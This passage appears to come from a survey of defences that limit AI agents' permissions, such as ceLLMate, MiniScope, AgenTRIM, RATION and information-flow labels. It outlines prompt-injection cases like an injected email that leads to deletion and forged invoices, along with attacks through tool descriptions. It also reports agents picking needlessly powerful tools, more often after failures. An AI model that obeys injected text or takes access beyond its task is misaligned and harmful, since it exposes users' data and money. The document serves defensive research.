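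Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) got much better predictions in *ceLLMate*, a system for agents that operate a web browser. A website's developers or another trusted party write a menu of policies for the site, such as "view the shopping cart" or "place an order up to a set amount". A language model reads the user's request and names the websites involved. For each site, the model selects the smallest set of policies that is enough for the task and fills in details such as the maximum price. The user confirms the selection before the agent starts.

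Meng and colleagues argue that this is easier than writing rules from scratch, because the model does not have to foresee every step of the task. When several policies on the menu cover the same action, the policy writers must order them by how much each allows. Otherwise there might be no definite smallest set.

On 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks, GPT-5.1 selected exactly the right policies for 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 98% and Claude Opus 4.5 for 99%. Noyan's fine-tuned classifier granted too much access on 23% of its tasks, so it was exactly right on at most 77%.

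Larger models probably account for part of the difference, but the wording of the tasks matters too. Meng and colleagues took tasks from an existing benchmark, some of them vague, and rewrote them to include realistic constraints and mention the website naturally. They therefore measured how well a model translates a clear request. Even then, the models found values, such as a maximum price, harder to get right than policies. On 32 shopping tasks that required such a value, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases.

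The errors fall into three types:

- **Confusing two objects.** A user asked for a new wishlist with a sofa under $300 on it. The model allowed the agent to add items to the shopping cart, with a price limit, and not to the wishlist. This one confusion produced both an over-grant and an under-grant.
- **Granting too much.** Someone who creates a GitHub repository can also set its visibility or add starter files. If the policy descriptions do not make clear which policy covers these options, the model may select extra ones.
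- **Granting too little.** A user asked the agent to create a board on a shopping site and then rename it. The model allowed only the creation. Meng and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of language models to concentrate on the most prominent part of an instruction.

Better descriptions might prevent many errors of the first two types. The third is more awkward, because the request stated both actions plainly.

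Correctly predicting which permissions a task needs can block many attacks. Meng and colleagues tested two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it, and the model selected the right policies for both. They then replaced the agent with scripts that directly pursued 12 attacker goals, such as deleting projects or registering the attacker's access key. The system blocked all 12. This is a hard test of enforcement because the scripts acted like an agent completely controlled by an attacker. But all 12 goals required actions outside the granted permissions. During the commenting task, an attacker could still have used the agent to post a malicious comment, since the task required permission to comment.

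### Where the wording runs out

All these judges should handle Request A ("What meetings do I have on Friday?") well, though ceLLMate might refuse it because its rules require the user to name the website, and the office manager has not named a calendar service. For the same reason, ceLLMate grants nothing for "purchase a coffee maker". An assistant connected to only one calendar does not need such a rule.

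The permissions needed for Request B ("Tell Jane I will be 15 minutes late") depend on whether Jane is a colleague, and the message doesn't include that information. A classifier can only guess from the style of the message, but ordinary code can look her up in the company directory. Noyan's fixed list similarly did better than the classifier on external email.

Request C ("Deal with what the caterer's email asks for") is data-dependent, so no lookup of this kind can help. If one in five emails from caterers contains a bill, the best possible classifier would give "pay invoices" a score of 0.2 every time the office manager typed this request. The assistant could never pay if the threshold were above 0.2, and one task in five would fail, while a threshold below 0.2 would always let it pay, and four grants in five would be over-grants. More training would not help, because the same request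 needs different permissions on different days.

ceLLMate grants no access when a request is this open. Meng and colleagues give the example of an instruction to follow the commands on a website, and point out that a human security expert would also struggle to choose a policy for it. Refusing is safe, but the office manager still has to deal with the caterer.

Noyan's test set probably contains few requests like C. The expert could hardly have agreed so closely with the original labels if the wording had left it unclear which permissions were necessary. An assistant whose users often write requests like C would have higher error rates than those in the tables.

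### Computing permissions from the agent's plan

Another approach is to wait until the agent has made a plan. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) has the agent list the calls it intends to make, then computes the smallest set of permissions that covers them.

The permissions are OAuth scopes, the bundles of operations that services such as Gmail already use when a person connects an outside app. MiniScope puts the scopes in a hierarchy by comparing their contents. A scope that includes everything in another is broader and sits above it. The names can be misleading, since some Google Calendar scopes that sound narrow allow more operations than ones that sound general.

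Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more scopes than the plan needs. Suppose a plan first lists the user's calendars and then fetches Friday's events. Scope P allows three operations, including the first call. Scope Q allows four, including both calls. This method grants P because it is the narrowest scope for the first call, then grants Q because the second call requires it, even though Q alone would have been enough. Such overlaps are common. For example, 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the hierarchy.

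Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an optimization problem. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the system grants scope $v$ and 0 if it does not, and let $\text{cost}(v)$ be the number of operations that the scope allows. The solver minimizes

$$\sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v$$

on the condition that at least one granted scope covers each call in the plan. In the example, P and Q together cost 7, while Q alone costs 4, so the solver picks Q.

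A solver is better than a language model at choosing the smallest set of permissions for a task. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose this set, proprietary models found it in 70% to 83% of cases and open-source models in 20% to 34%. The solver also showed that six real connectors, which link AI assistants to services, had more access than they needed.

The resulting permissions are the fewest the plan needs, but the plan may not match what the user wanted. The agent writes the plan, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the agent may be wrong or under an attacker's influence. They rely on the user to approve each new scope. Scopes also cover types of operation, so a scope for sending email allows email to a stranger as well as to Jane.

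Zhu and colleagues illustrate MiniScope with a data-dependent task. A user asks the agent to answer the latest email about an event. The agent first plans only to read, and the user approves read-only access. The email contains an injected instruction, and the agent's new plan is to send a reply and delete a message. MiniScope then requests full access to the mailbox. The user refuses and the whole task stops, which blocks the attack but also prevents the legitimate reply from being sent.

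This protection depends on users reading the prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, 18% to 60% of cases needed confirmation, depending on the type of user. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those approvals were surely correct, but a user who nearly always clicks "allow" may not notice the one plan that includes a deletion.

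### Filtering at each step

AgenTRIM, the system that Betser and colleagues built, makes its decision even later. Before deployment, it sorts the agent's tools into low-risk ones, which only read, and high-risk ones, which change something. At every step the agent proposes one or more calls, and a fixed rule determines which tools are available:

- If all the proposed tools are high-risk, the agent gets exactly those tools.
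- Otherwise, it gets all the low-risk tools and no high-risk ones. Any high-risk call has to wait for a later step.

This rule alone would not stop an injected payment, because the agent can propose the payment by itself. A language model therefore judges each high-risk call. The model receives only a short summary of the task's progress, which another component writes after each step, and not the agent's reasoning.

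On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Betser and colleagues reduced attack success from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent also completed more tasks when it was not under attack (77.1%, up from 71.1%), possibly because the progress summaries kept it from calling the same tool repeatedly. The system took about 1.8 times as long and cost twice as much to run. Removing the judge raised attack success, so the tool rule is only part of the defense.

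Most of the remaining successful attacks came from a single injection that told the agent to visit a website. Visiting a website counts as reading, so the judge never reviewed it, and the attack worked in about half of the attempts. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading can be high-risk, for example when the data is confidential, and suggest that each organization decide which actions to treat as high-risk. In their tests, treating every tool as low-risk sharply increased attack success, while treating every tool as high-risk meant the agent completed far fewer tasks.

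For request C, the assistant could open the caterer's email with its reading tools and then propose a payment. The summary given to the judge would state that the user asked the assistant to deal with the email and that the email contains a bill. This is good evidence that the task needs a payment, but it does little to show that the bill is genuine. The summary is also based on the tools' output, so text from the attacker's email can affect it.

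*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) adds a requirement that might help here. At each step, the agent sees only the tools that are causally necessary to get from the current state to the goal. A necessary tool that is risky stays hidden unless there is trusted evidence of authorization. For example, a payment tool could stay hidden until the office manager approved the bill, however convincing the caterer's email was.

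### Whether the agent could restrain itself

MiniScope and AgenTRIM both start from what the agent proposes, so they work best if the agent requests little access. If agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could complete the task, a separate judge would matter less.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the study in which 6 of 11 agents often chose needlessly powerful tools, tests this directly. In each of its 544 scenarios, the agent has a task and six tools, three of them more powerful than the others. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a more powerful one. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose one 64.9% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each did so less than 10% of the time.

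Errors make agents less careful. The simulation makes the weaker tools fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one weaker tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

These may not all be mistakes. A person who had seen two tools fail might also try something different, which the benchmark counts as excessive because a third weak tool was still available. But a company would not want a brief network failure to push its agents toward administrator access.

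General safety training did not reliably help. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the rate at which it chose needlessly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, since none of the scenarios requires a refusal. Training aimed at this tendency worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%. Instructions to prefer weaker tools also helped, but less so after tools had failed.

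Agents might also choose badly because they aren't told how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added this information to the tool descriptions. This reduced needlessly powerful choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, agents mainly tried weaker tools first and then switched to a powerful one anyway. In the best case, which also included an explicit least-privilege instruction, the share of scenarios that an agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

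The benchmark measures how often agents choose needlessly powerful tools when nobody is attacking them. The strongest models already chose well most of the time, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that follows an injected instruction will ask for whichever tool the attacker needs, even if it normally prefers the weakest one.

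## Turning a risk score into a set of permissions

Even with an accurate prediction of what a task needs, the judge has to consider how harmful each permission could be and how likely somebody is to misuse it before granting it. Researchers worked on this problem for human staff long before anyone had to solve it for agents.

### Pricing access for people

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the Pentagon's rules for classified information and concluded that they were so rigid that people got around them. According to The Washington Times (2004), staff deliberately gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings, and troops relied on improvised practices to protect unclassified imagery from Predator drones. Often granting people too little access had made the system less secure, because people who can't do their work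 within the rules stop following them.

JASON wanted access to depend on the risk of each transaction, not just on the sensitivity of the document. A cleared person who views a document once on a secure screen poses less risk than the same person with a paper copy, but an ordinary permission to see the document covers both. The Federation of American Scientists (2004) quotes JASON as wanting risk "increased to its tolerable maximum (but no higher)" rather than minimized. An organization that stays far below that maximum withholds information that its people could have used.

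JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens. One token stood for the risk of giving an average person with a Secret clearance one day's access to one document, on screen only. Tokens for other kinds of access would have their own values, so people could trade them. But JASON gave no method for calculating those values. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues pointed this out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007), where they tried to supply one.

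### A band between allow and deny

Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of that damage. They replace the usual yes-or-no decision with three or more bands of risk. The system allows access below a "soft boundary" and refuses it above a "hard boundary". Between the two, it allows access but takes precautions, such as extra logging, or deducts the risk from the person's risk budget.

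To estimate the probability that a reader leaks a document, they start with an index of temptation. If $s$ is the reader's clearance level and $o$ is the document's sensitivity level, then

$$T = \frac{a^{-(s - o)}}{m - o}$$

Here $a$ is a constant greater than 1, and $m$ is a sensitivity level so high that no machine should make the decision. Temptation grows as the document becomes more sensitive or the reader less trusted, and it never reaches zero, because Cheng and colleagues assume that nobody is completely trustworthy. An S-shaped curve converts the index into a probability:

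$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(T - T_0)}}$$

$T_0$ is the level of temptation at which the probability of a leak is 50%, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The full model adds a second probability for accidental leaks.

In this example, $a = 10$, $m = 5$, $k = 1$ and $T_0 = 5$. The document is at level 3, and disclosing it would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The soft boundary is 50 units and the hard boundary is 800.

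| Reader's clearance | Temptation | Probability of a leak | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 11 | Allow |
| Level 2 | 5 | 50% | 500 | Allow, and charge 450 units |
| Level 1 | 50 | nearly 100% | 1,000 | Deny |

A conventional system would refuse both of the last two readers. The middle band helps people whose needs nobody can predict. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a hedge fund manager who occasionally needs confidential details about one stock, which could be any stock. Under conventional rules, the company must open either all of its files to the manager or none. A budget lets the manager open any one file, but not all of them.

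Every constant in these formulas is a guess. Cheng and colleagues argue that any access rule is a guess about future behavior, and that a conventional clearance is also a guess, only a less visible one. They recommend ranking accesses from least to most risky before assigning probabilities, because people can compare two risks more reliably than they can estimate the probability of one.

Cheng and colleagues' prototype applied this flexible rule only to human readers. Programs inside the system had to follow a strict version that never let them read above their level. Cheng and colleagues also proposed that managers review what each person achieved with the risk they took, which would give people a reason to use their risk budget carefully. Such a review doesn't deter an agent, so an agent's middle band needs another safeguard, such as a human's approval.

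### The rule for one permission

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for agents. Consider a single permission, and let

- $p$ be the probability that the request is hostile, meaning that somebody will misuse the permission if the agent has it,
- $L$ be the loss from that misuse,
- $q$ be the probability that an honest request needs the permission, and
- $B$ be the cost of wrongly withholding it.

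Granting the permission has an expected loss of $pL$. Withholding it only does harm when the request is honest and needs the permission, so the expected loss is $(1 - p)qB$. The judge should grant the permission when the first number is smaller:

$$pL < (1 - p)\,qB \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{qB}{qB + L}$$

With $B = 1$, so that the unit of loss is one wrongly withheld permission, the office assistant's limits might look like this:

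| Permission and request | $q$ | $L$ | Grant if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar, for request A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pay invoices, for an explicit request to pay | 1 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Pay invoices, for request C | 0.2 | 100 | 0.0020 |
| Pay invoices, for request A | 0.001 | 100 | 0.00001 |

The assistant may read the calendar even if almost half of such requests are hostile, but it may not make a payment if even one request in a hundred is. The last row shows that the rule includes least privilege, because even a tiny risk of misuse outweighs the benefit of a permission that the task almost certainly doesn't need.

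For request C, the danger is in the email rather than the office manager's request. The judge has not read the email, so it can only use the general rate of fraud among such emails. If more than one in 500 are fraudulent, the rule withholds the payment permission, although a fifth of these tasks need it.

Narrowing a permission can affect the decision more than improving the estimate of $p$. Suppose the payment tool can pay only the caterer's usual account, up to $900. If that reduces $L$ from 100 to 1, the limit for an explicit payment request rises from about 0.01 to 0.5.

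A weakness of the rule is that it considers permissions one at a time. Reading the salary file or emailing an outsider may be fairly harmless by itself, but an agent that can do both can leak everyone's salary. A judge needs to assign a loss to that pair, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of tools.

### When to ask instead

The judge can also ask a person. Let $c$ be the cost of the interruption and $m$ the share of attacks that the person approves by mistake. Asking then has an expected loss of $c + pmL$, which is lower than the loss from granting or withholding when

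$$\frac{c}{(1 - m)L} < p < \frac{qB - c}{qB + mL}$$

These limits correspond to Cheng and colleagues' soft and hard boundaries. In an example with an explicit payment request, $q = B = 1$, $L = 100$, and an interruption is a twentieth as harmful as a wrongly withheld permission. If the person catches every attack, the system should ask for approval whenever $p$ is between 0.0005 and 0.95. If the person misses half of the attacks, the range shrinks to between 0.001 and 0.019. If they miss nine in ten, it shrinks to between 0.005 and 0.010, so approval prompts have almost no value.

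The confirmation prompt also has to go to the right person. When a trainee is trying to make an unauthorized payment, asking the trainee to confirm it accomplishes nothing, so the prompt must go to a supervisor.

For the calendar, where $L = 1$, asking makes sense only if $p$ is above 0.05, even if the user never makes a mistake. Asking before opening the calendar uses up attention that the user will need for payments.

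### Where the probability could come from

The hardest input to obtain is $p$. A company could start with the share of its past requests that turned out to be hostile, then adjust that figure with a detector. The result depends heavily on the starting figure.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of hostile requests and 1% of honest ones, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 honest ones. A flagged request then has only a 0.9% chance of being hostile, just under the limit for an explicit payment request. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, that chance rises to 8.3%, far above the limit. A company can't tell which case applies unless it knows how often people attack it. Benchmarks are little help in estimating that rate, because their designers choose how many runs to attack.

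A language model can state the probability that a request is hostile, but the number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the requests rated as 1% likely to be hostile turn out to be so. This is difficult to check at the low probabilities that matter for payments. If the model were perfectly calibrated, about two of every 1,000 requests it rated at 0.2% would be attacks, but finding none or five would not be surprising. Any attack that nobody noticed would also be missing from the count.

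The evidence on $q$, the probability of need, is slightly better. In Noyan's experiment, the tasks needed most of the permissions that the judges scored highly. But these were honest requests, and the rule for payments depends on very small probabilities of attack. Attackers also have reason to make their requests look safe, so a well-calibrated model can become badly calibrated once they learn which requests it rates as safe.

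### A risk score and an uncertainty score

Some designs avoid estimating $p$. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, have a company give each tool a fixed risk score based on its importance to the business. The agent states its goal, and a language model writes a list of the permissions that the goal requires. It then produces two more numbers:

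1. A composite risk score for the whole task. The simplest version is the highest score of any tool on the list, and a weighted sum is another option.
2. An uncertainty score from 0 to 1 for the model's own list of permissions. The system could obtain this by running the model several times, or by running several models, and measuring how much the lists differ.

If either number exceeds its threshold, a human security officer decides. Otherwise the system issues a short-lived credential automatically.

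Fleming and colleagues give two examples with a risk threshold of 8.0 and an uncertainty threshold of 0.6. In the first, a security agent wants to isolate a compromised database and restore it from a backup. Changing the firewall scores 9.5 and restoring the backup 7.0, so the composite risk is 9.5. The situation is unusual and the uncertainty is 0.75. Both numbers exceed their thresholds, so a human reviews the plan and the agent receives a credential that lasts about ten minutes. In the second, an agent counts the day's new sales leads and posts the total in a chat channel. This task has a risk of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so the system approves it without human review.

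The second example also shows that taking the maximum score can understate the risk of combining permissions. Reading the leads scores 3.0 and posting to the channel scores 2.0, so the two together score 3.0, even though an agent with both permissions could post the customers' details instead of the total.

The uncertainty score measures how uncertain the model is about which permissions the task requires, so it is little help in detecting a dishonest request. "Pay this invoice" is just as clear from a thief as from the office manager. Only the risk threshold would stop the thief's payment, and it would stop the office manager's payments too, because a fixed risk score doesn't depend on who makes the request.

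Fleming and colleagues have the model calculate the composite score. Ordinary code can find the largest of a few numbers without the risk that a cleverly worded goal changes the answer, so using a language model here seems unnecessary. They ran no experiments, and they leave calibration and attacks on the judge to future work.

### A penalty for risky tools

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, which hides a risky tool until there is trusted evidence of authorization, also uses risk to choose between different ways of doing a task. The method, risk-aware causal gating, searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal and gives each sequence a score:

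$$\text{score} = \sum_i c_i + \lambda \sum_i r_i$$

The sum runs over the tools in a sequence, and the method selects the sequence with the lowest score. The ordinary cost of a tool, $c_i$, is 1 in the experiments. The value of $r_i$ is 0 for tools that only read, 1 for changes the user can easily reverse, such as moving a file, and 4 for actions that can't be reversed, are visible to outsiders or involve money. The operator sets $\lambda$ according to how much risk the company accepts.

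Suppose the agent can reach its goal with one high-risk tool or three low-risk ones. The first route scores $1 + 4\lambda$, the second scores 3, and the lower score wins. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the high-risk route wins with a score of 2. At the default of $\lambda = 2$, it scores 9, so the low-risk route wins. In general, a low-risk route with $d$ extra steps wins when $\lambda$ is above $d/4$.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* reports tests on 182 invented tasks with a simple program in place of the agent. The program followed every injected instruction whenever the tool it required was visible, so every injection succeeded when all tools were visible. When only the causally necessary tools were visible, regardless of risk, 25% succeeded. Risk-aware gating reduced this from 25% to zero, and the same drop occurred with seven language models.

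The penalty formula probably contributed little to the protection against injection. Injection success was zero at every value of $\lambda$ tested, so the protection must have come from the authorization requirement. The penalty did affect how many tasks the agent finished. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent completed 89% of them, because the formula still favored risky shortcuts, which the authorization check then blocked. From $\lambda = 1$ upward, the agent took the longer routes and completed every task.

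When the researchers let injected text forge the authorization, 25% of attacks succeeded again. They wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, so the effects may be larger or smaller for other agents.

### Giving the agent less to lose

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSandbox, a framework that reduces the possible loss $L$ by limiting what the agent knows. A persistent agent keeps the user's profile, which may include card numbers, contacts and preferences. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that deals with the outside world and lasts only until the task is over. A data minimizer gives the temporary agent only the personal data the task requires. Two other components check messages to and from outside services and clean up the temporary agent's answer before the persistent agent sees it.

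In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and a compromised hotel service tries to get the agent to reveal the user's social security number. The temporary agent can't reveal the number because it never received it. The same approach would make external email a safer permission for the office assistant. If the assistant has access to all the company's files, a leak might cause a loss of 50 units, and the limit on $p$ would be about 0.02. With access to only the guest list for the catered lunch, the loss might be 2 units and the limit would be 0.33.

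Deciding which data a task requires is another prediction problem. AgentSandbox adjusts its data-sharing rules by trial and error, using a score that rewards completed tasks and penalizes unnecessary disclosure. When the rules do not clearly justify a disclosure, the system can prompt the user for a reason.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaged over the benchmark's four groups of tasks, AgentSandbox did better than the tool filter on every measure:

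| | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 44.4% | 58.8% | 83.8% |
| Tool filter | 8.9% | 60.1% | 71.2% |
| AgentSandbox | 4.3% | 65.0% | 82.0% |

Zhang and colleagues switched on all of AgentSandbox's components together in this comparison, so we can't tell from the results how much the data minimizer contributed. They call the evaluation preliminary.

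### Limits learned from past runs

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, returns to JASON's idea of risk that a system can measure. It notes that few organizations adopted this idea for human staff, perhaps because simpler methods worked well enough for people. Agents act much faster than people, and the threat of punishment does not deter them, so Du and colleagues think measured risk suits agents better.

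Their system, RATION, released in October 2026, does not estimate the probability of an attack. It assumes that the user's request is honest, and it looks for actions that the user ruled out or that are unusual for the type of task. It builds its policy in four steps:

1. A language model sorts past requests into categories such as "scheduling" or "payments".
2. For each category, the system lists every tool that the agent used in past runs without attacks. This becomes the list of allowed tools.
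3. It also records how many tool calls each run made, how many of those calls changed something or contacted an outsider, and how many tokens (pieces of text) the model processed. The 95th percentile of each number becomes a threshold.
4. When a new request arrives, a language model picks the category and extracts any limits that the user stated, such as a recipient, a maximum payment or a maximum number of emails.

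For example, if there are 40 past scheduling runs, the system sorts them from fewest to most tool calls and takes the 38th. If that run made nine calls, the threshold is nine. With fewer than 20 runs, the threshold is the highest number of calls in any of them. Requests that fit no category get a fallback policy.

Ordinary code then checks each tool call. It blocks any call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool not on the list. The response is milder when a run exceeds a threshold, because about one honest run in twenty will do so too. The system holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. This works like the middle band, except that the agent, not a human, reviews the action.

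Du and colleagues added the parts of the policy one at a time to see which ones mattered. They tested on the telecom tasks from DTap, a recent benchmark with attacks that an AI agent devised, and on the open-ended tasks from AgentDyn.

| Controls in use | Telecom: attack success | Telecom: utility under attack | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 80.6% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
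| Stated limits on single actions | 17.2% | 79.3% | 22.4% | 59.4% |
| + stated limits on totals | 14.7% | 78.5% | 9.1% | 63.0% |
| + list of allowed tools | 6.4% | 77.0% | 5.9% | 63.6% |
| + thresholds from past runs | 6.4% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Limits the user stated in the request account for more than three quarters of the reduction in both cases. The thresholds, which are the most novel part of the design, had no effect on attack success on the telecom tasks. They lowered it on AgentDyn, but utility under attack also fell by about six points.

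Using the 80th percentile or the maximum instead of the 95th changed attack success by less than one percentage point. Sorting requests into categories also had only a small effect, since attack success was 7.5% with a single policy for all telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% with categories. Most of RATION's protection therefore comes from translating the user's own words into firm limits rather than from judging how risky the task is.

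### Comparing defenses on four benchmarks

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defenses, using GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other benchmarks. The table shows RATION, the tool filter and two of the strongest alternatives. Progent checks calls against rules about tools and their inputs. AttriGuard reruns the agent with altered content to check whether outside text caused a tool call. Each cell lists attack success first, then utility under attack.

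| | DTap | AgentDyn | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.7% / 65.7% | 53.7% / 55.1% | 62.5% / 58.2% | 46.8% / 47.5% |
| Tool filter | 11.2% / 27.3% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.4% / 23.8% | 9.5% / 47.5% |
| Progent | 31.1% / 63.4% | 2.2% / 4.1% | 7.1% / 64.3% | 0.7% / 48.0% |
| AttriGuard | 26.6% / 58.0% | 1.7% / 35.9% | 2.5% / 70.2% | 36.7% / 46.5% |
| RATION | 16.5% / 69.1% | 1.4% / 57.3% | 0.0% / 76.9% | 0.0% / 59.0% |

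None of the 13 beat RATION on both measures on any benchmark. The difference is clearest on AgentDyn, where the tool filter stopped every attack because the agent completed nothing. RATION left the agent about as useful there as it was with no defense.

In 100 attacked runs on DTap, RATION lets through about 5 more attacks than the tool filter but completes about 42 more tasks, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a successful attack does. If every run were attacked, the tool filter would be the better choice once a successful attack did more harm than about eight failed tasks. Most runs in real use contain no attack, and in those RATION completes 80.4% of tasks, compared with 29.0% for the tool filter. If one run in 1,000 contains an attack, a successful attack would have to do as much harm as roughly 9,700 failed tasks before the tool filter was the better choice. That much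 harm is conceivable if the agent controls a company's bank account, but not if it manages a calendar.

The tool filter may be better than this comparison suggests. With no attack, an agent using it completed only 34.5% of AgentDojo's tasks in Du and colleagues' experiments, but 71.2% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different models, and a filter that relies on one short prompt can easily perform differently across models. RATION also had an advantage because it learned from past runs of similar tasks in the same benchmark. A company with good logs would have the same advantage, provided that no attacks were hidden in them.

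RATION is less secure against attackers who know how it works. When Du and colleagues optimized attacks against it on the telecom tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks worked through the tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the system restored the original descriptions before each run, the best attacks succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

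RATION can also prevent harm when there is no attacker. In one test, the web address the user asked for did not exist. Without a defense, the agent did something unsafe, such as trying addresses the user hadn't mentioned, in 83.3% of runs. The best of the other defenses tested reduced that to 25.0%, and RATION reduced it to zero.

Request C would probably still be a problem. One of RATION's categories for AgentDyn covers requests that let outside content determine the action. If a single past run in that category paid a genuine bill, the payment tool is allowed in every later run in the category, however harmful a mistake would be. The office manager stated no limits for the system to extract, and paying one forged invoice takes too few calls to exceed any threshold. If the manager had added "and don't spend more than $200", the system would have blocked any larger payment.

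## Limiting tools according to who could have written the input

Judges that estimate need, harm or the chance of fraud have to interpret text, and in request C the important text comes from an outsider. A system can instead restrict tools based only on who could have written the text. If an outsider could have written it, the agent loses its most dangerous tools once it reads the text, whether the email contains a request for a headcount or an attack. Security researchers call this information-flow control, and its mathematics goes back to a 1976 paper by Denning.

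### Labels and how they spread

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks the data as untrusted if an outsider could have written it, and as trusted otherwise. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

When software combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label on both counts. If $W$ is the set of people who could have written something and $R$ is the set who may read it, then for data derived from both $a$ and $b$

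$$W = W(a) \cup W(b), \qquad R = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

A summary of the office manager's notes and the caterer's email could contain words from either person, so the summary is untrusted.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a language model used for a given answer. The cautious rule is therefore to treat everything the model writes, including its tool calls, as derived from all the text in its context. The context has its own label, which can become stricter as the agent reads but never looser.

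Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if the context and the inputs that led to it are trusted. Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

Request C ("Deal with what the caterer's email asks for") then runs as follows, if the company counts payments and external email as serious:

1. The office manager types the request. The context contains only trusted text, and all six permissions are available.
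2. The assistant asks to read the caterer's email, and the monitor allows it.
3. The email arrives with the label "untrusted", and the whole context becomes untrusted.
4. The monitor withdraws payments and external email. The assistant can still read email, files and the calendar, and write to colleagues.

If $A(\ell)$ is the set of permissions that the company allows in a context with label $\ell$, the agent holds $G(x) \cap A(\ell)$ at any moment. The judge's grant $G(x)$ can be broad because $A(\ell)$ shrinks automatically when outside text arrives. But it shrinks just as much when the text comes from a genuine caterer as when it comes from a thief, so even the genuine caterer's bill goes unpaid.

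The confidentiality label can restrict the remaining tools too. Suppose only the office manager and the head of personnel may read the salary file. If the assistant opens the file during request C, it can no longer write to Jane, because anything it writes might contain a salary.

A company can enforce either rule alone. With only the confidentiality rule, an injected instruction can still trigger tool calls, but not ones that send data to people who shouldn't have it. With only the integrity rule, the office manager can deliberately send a confidential file to an outside accountant, since no outsider influenced that decision.

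### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb apply the same idea without tracking individual pieces of data. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Willison warned against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. With all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

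In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) set a similar limit. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must start a new session with an empty context or work under supervision, such as human approval. Meta took the name from a rule for Google's Chromium browser. According to Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), that rule dates from 2019 and tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

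The important difference between Willison's rule and Meta's is "changes state". Willison, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft, while an injected agent can do plenty of other damage. For the office assistant, the two rules work out like this:

| Grant | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Read calendar (request A) | Allowed | Allowed |
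| Send internal email (request B) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read email, send internal email | Allowed | Allowed if the recipients are trusted |
| Read email, send external email | Forbidden | Forbidden without supervision |
| Read email, pay invoices | Not covered, unless a payment can carry data out | Forbidden without supervision |
| Pay invoices, send external email | Allowed | Allowed |

An inbox alone supplies two of the three ingredients, because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Adding the ability to send external email completes both lists. Adding payments completes only Meta's list, but for request C the payment is the greater danger. The combination in the last row is permissible because the assistant reads nothing written by an outsider.

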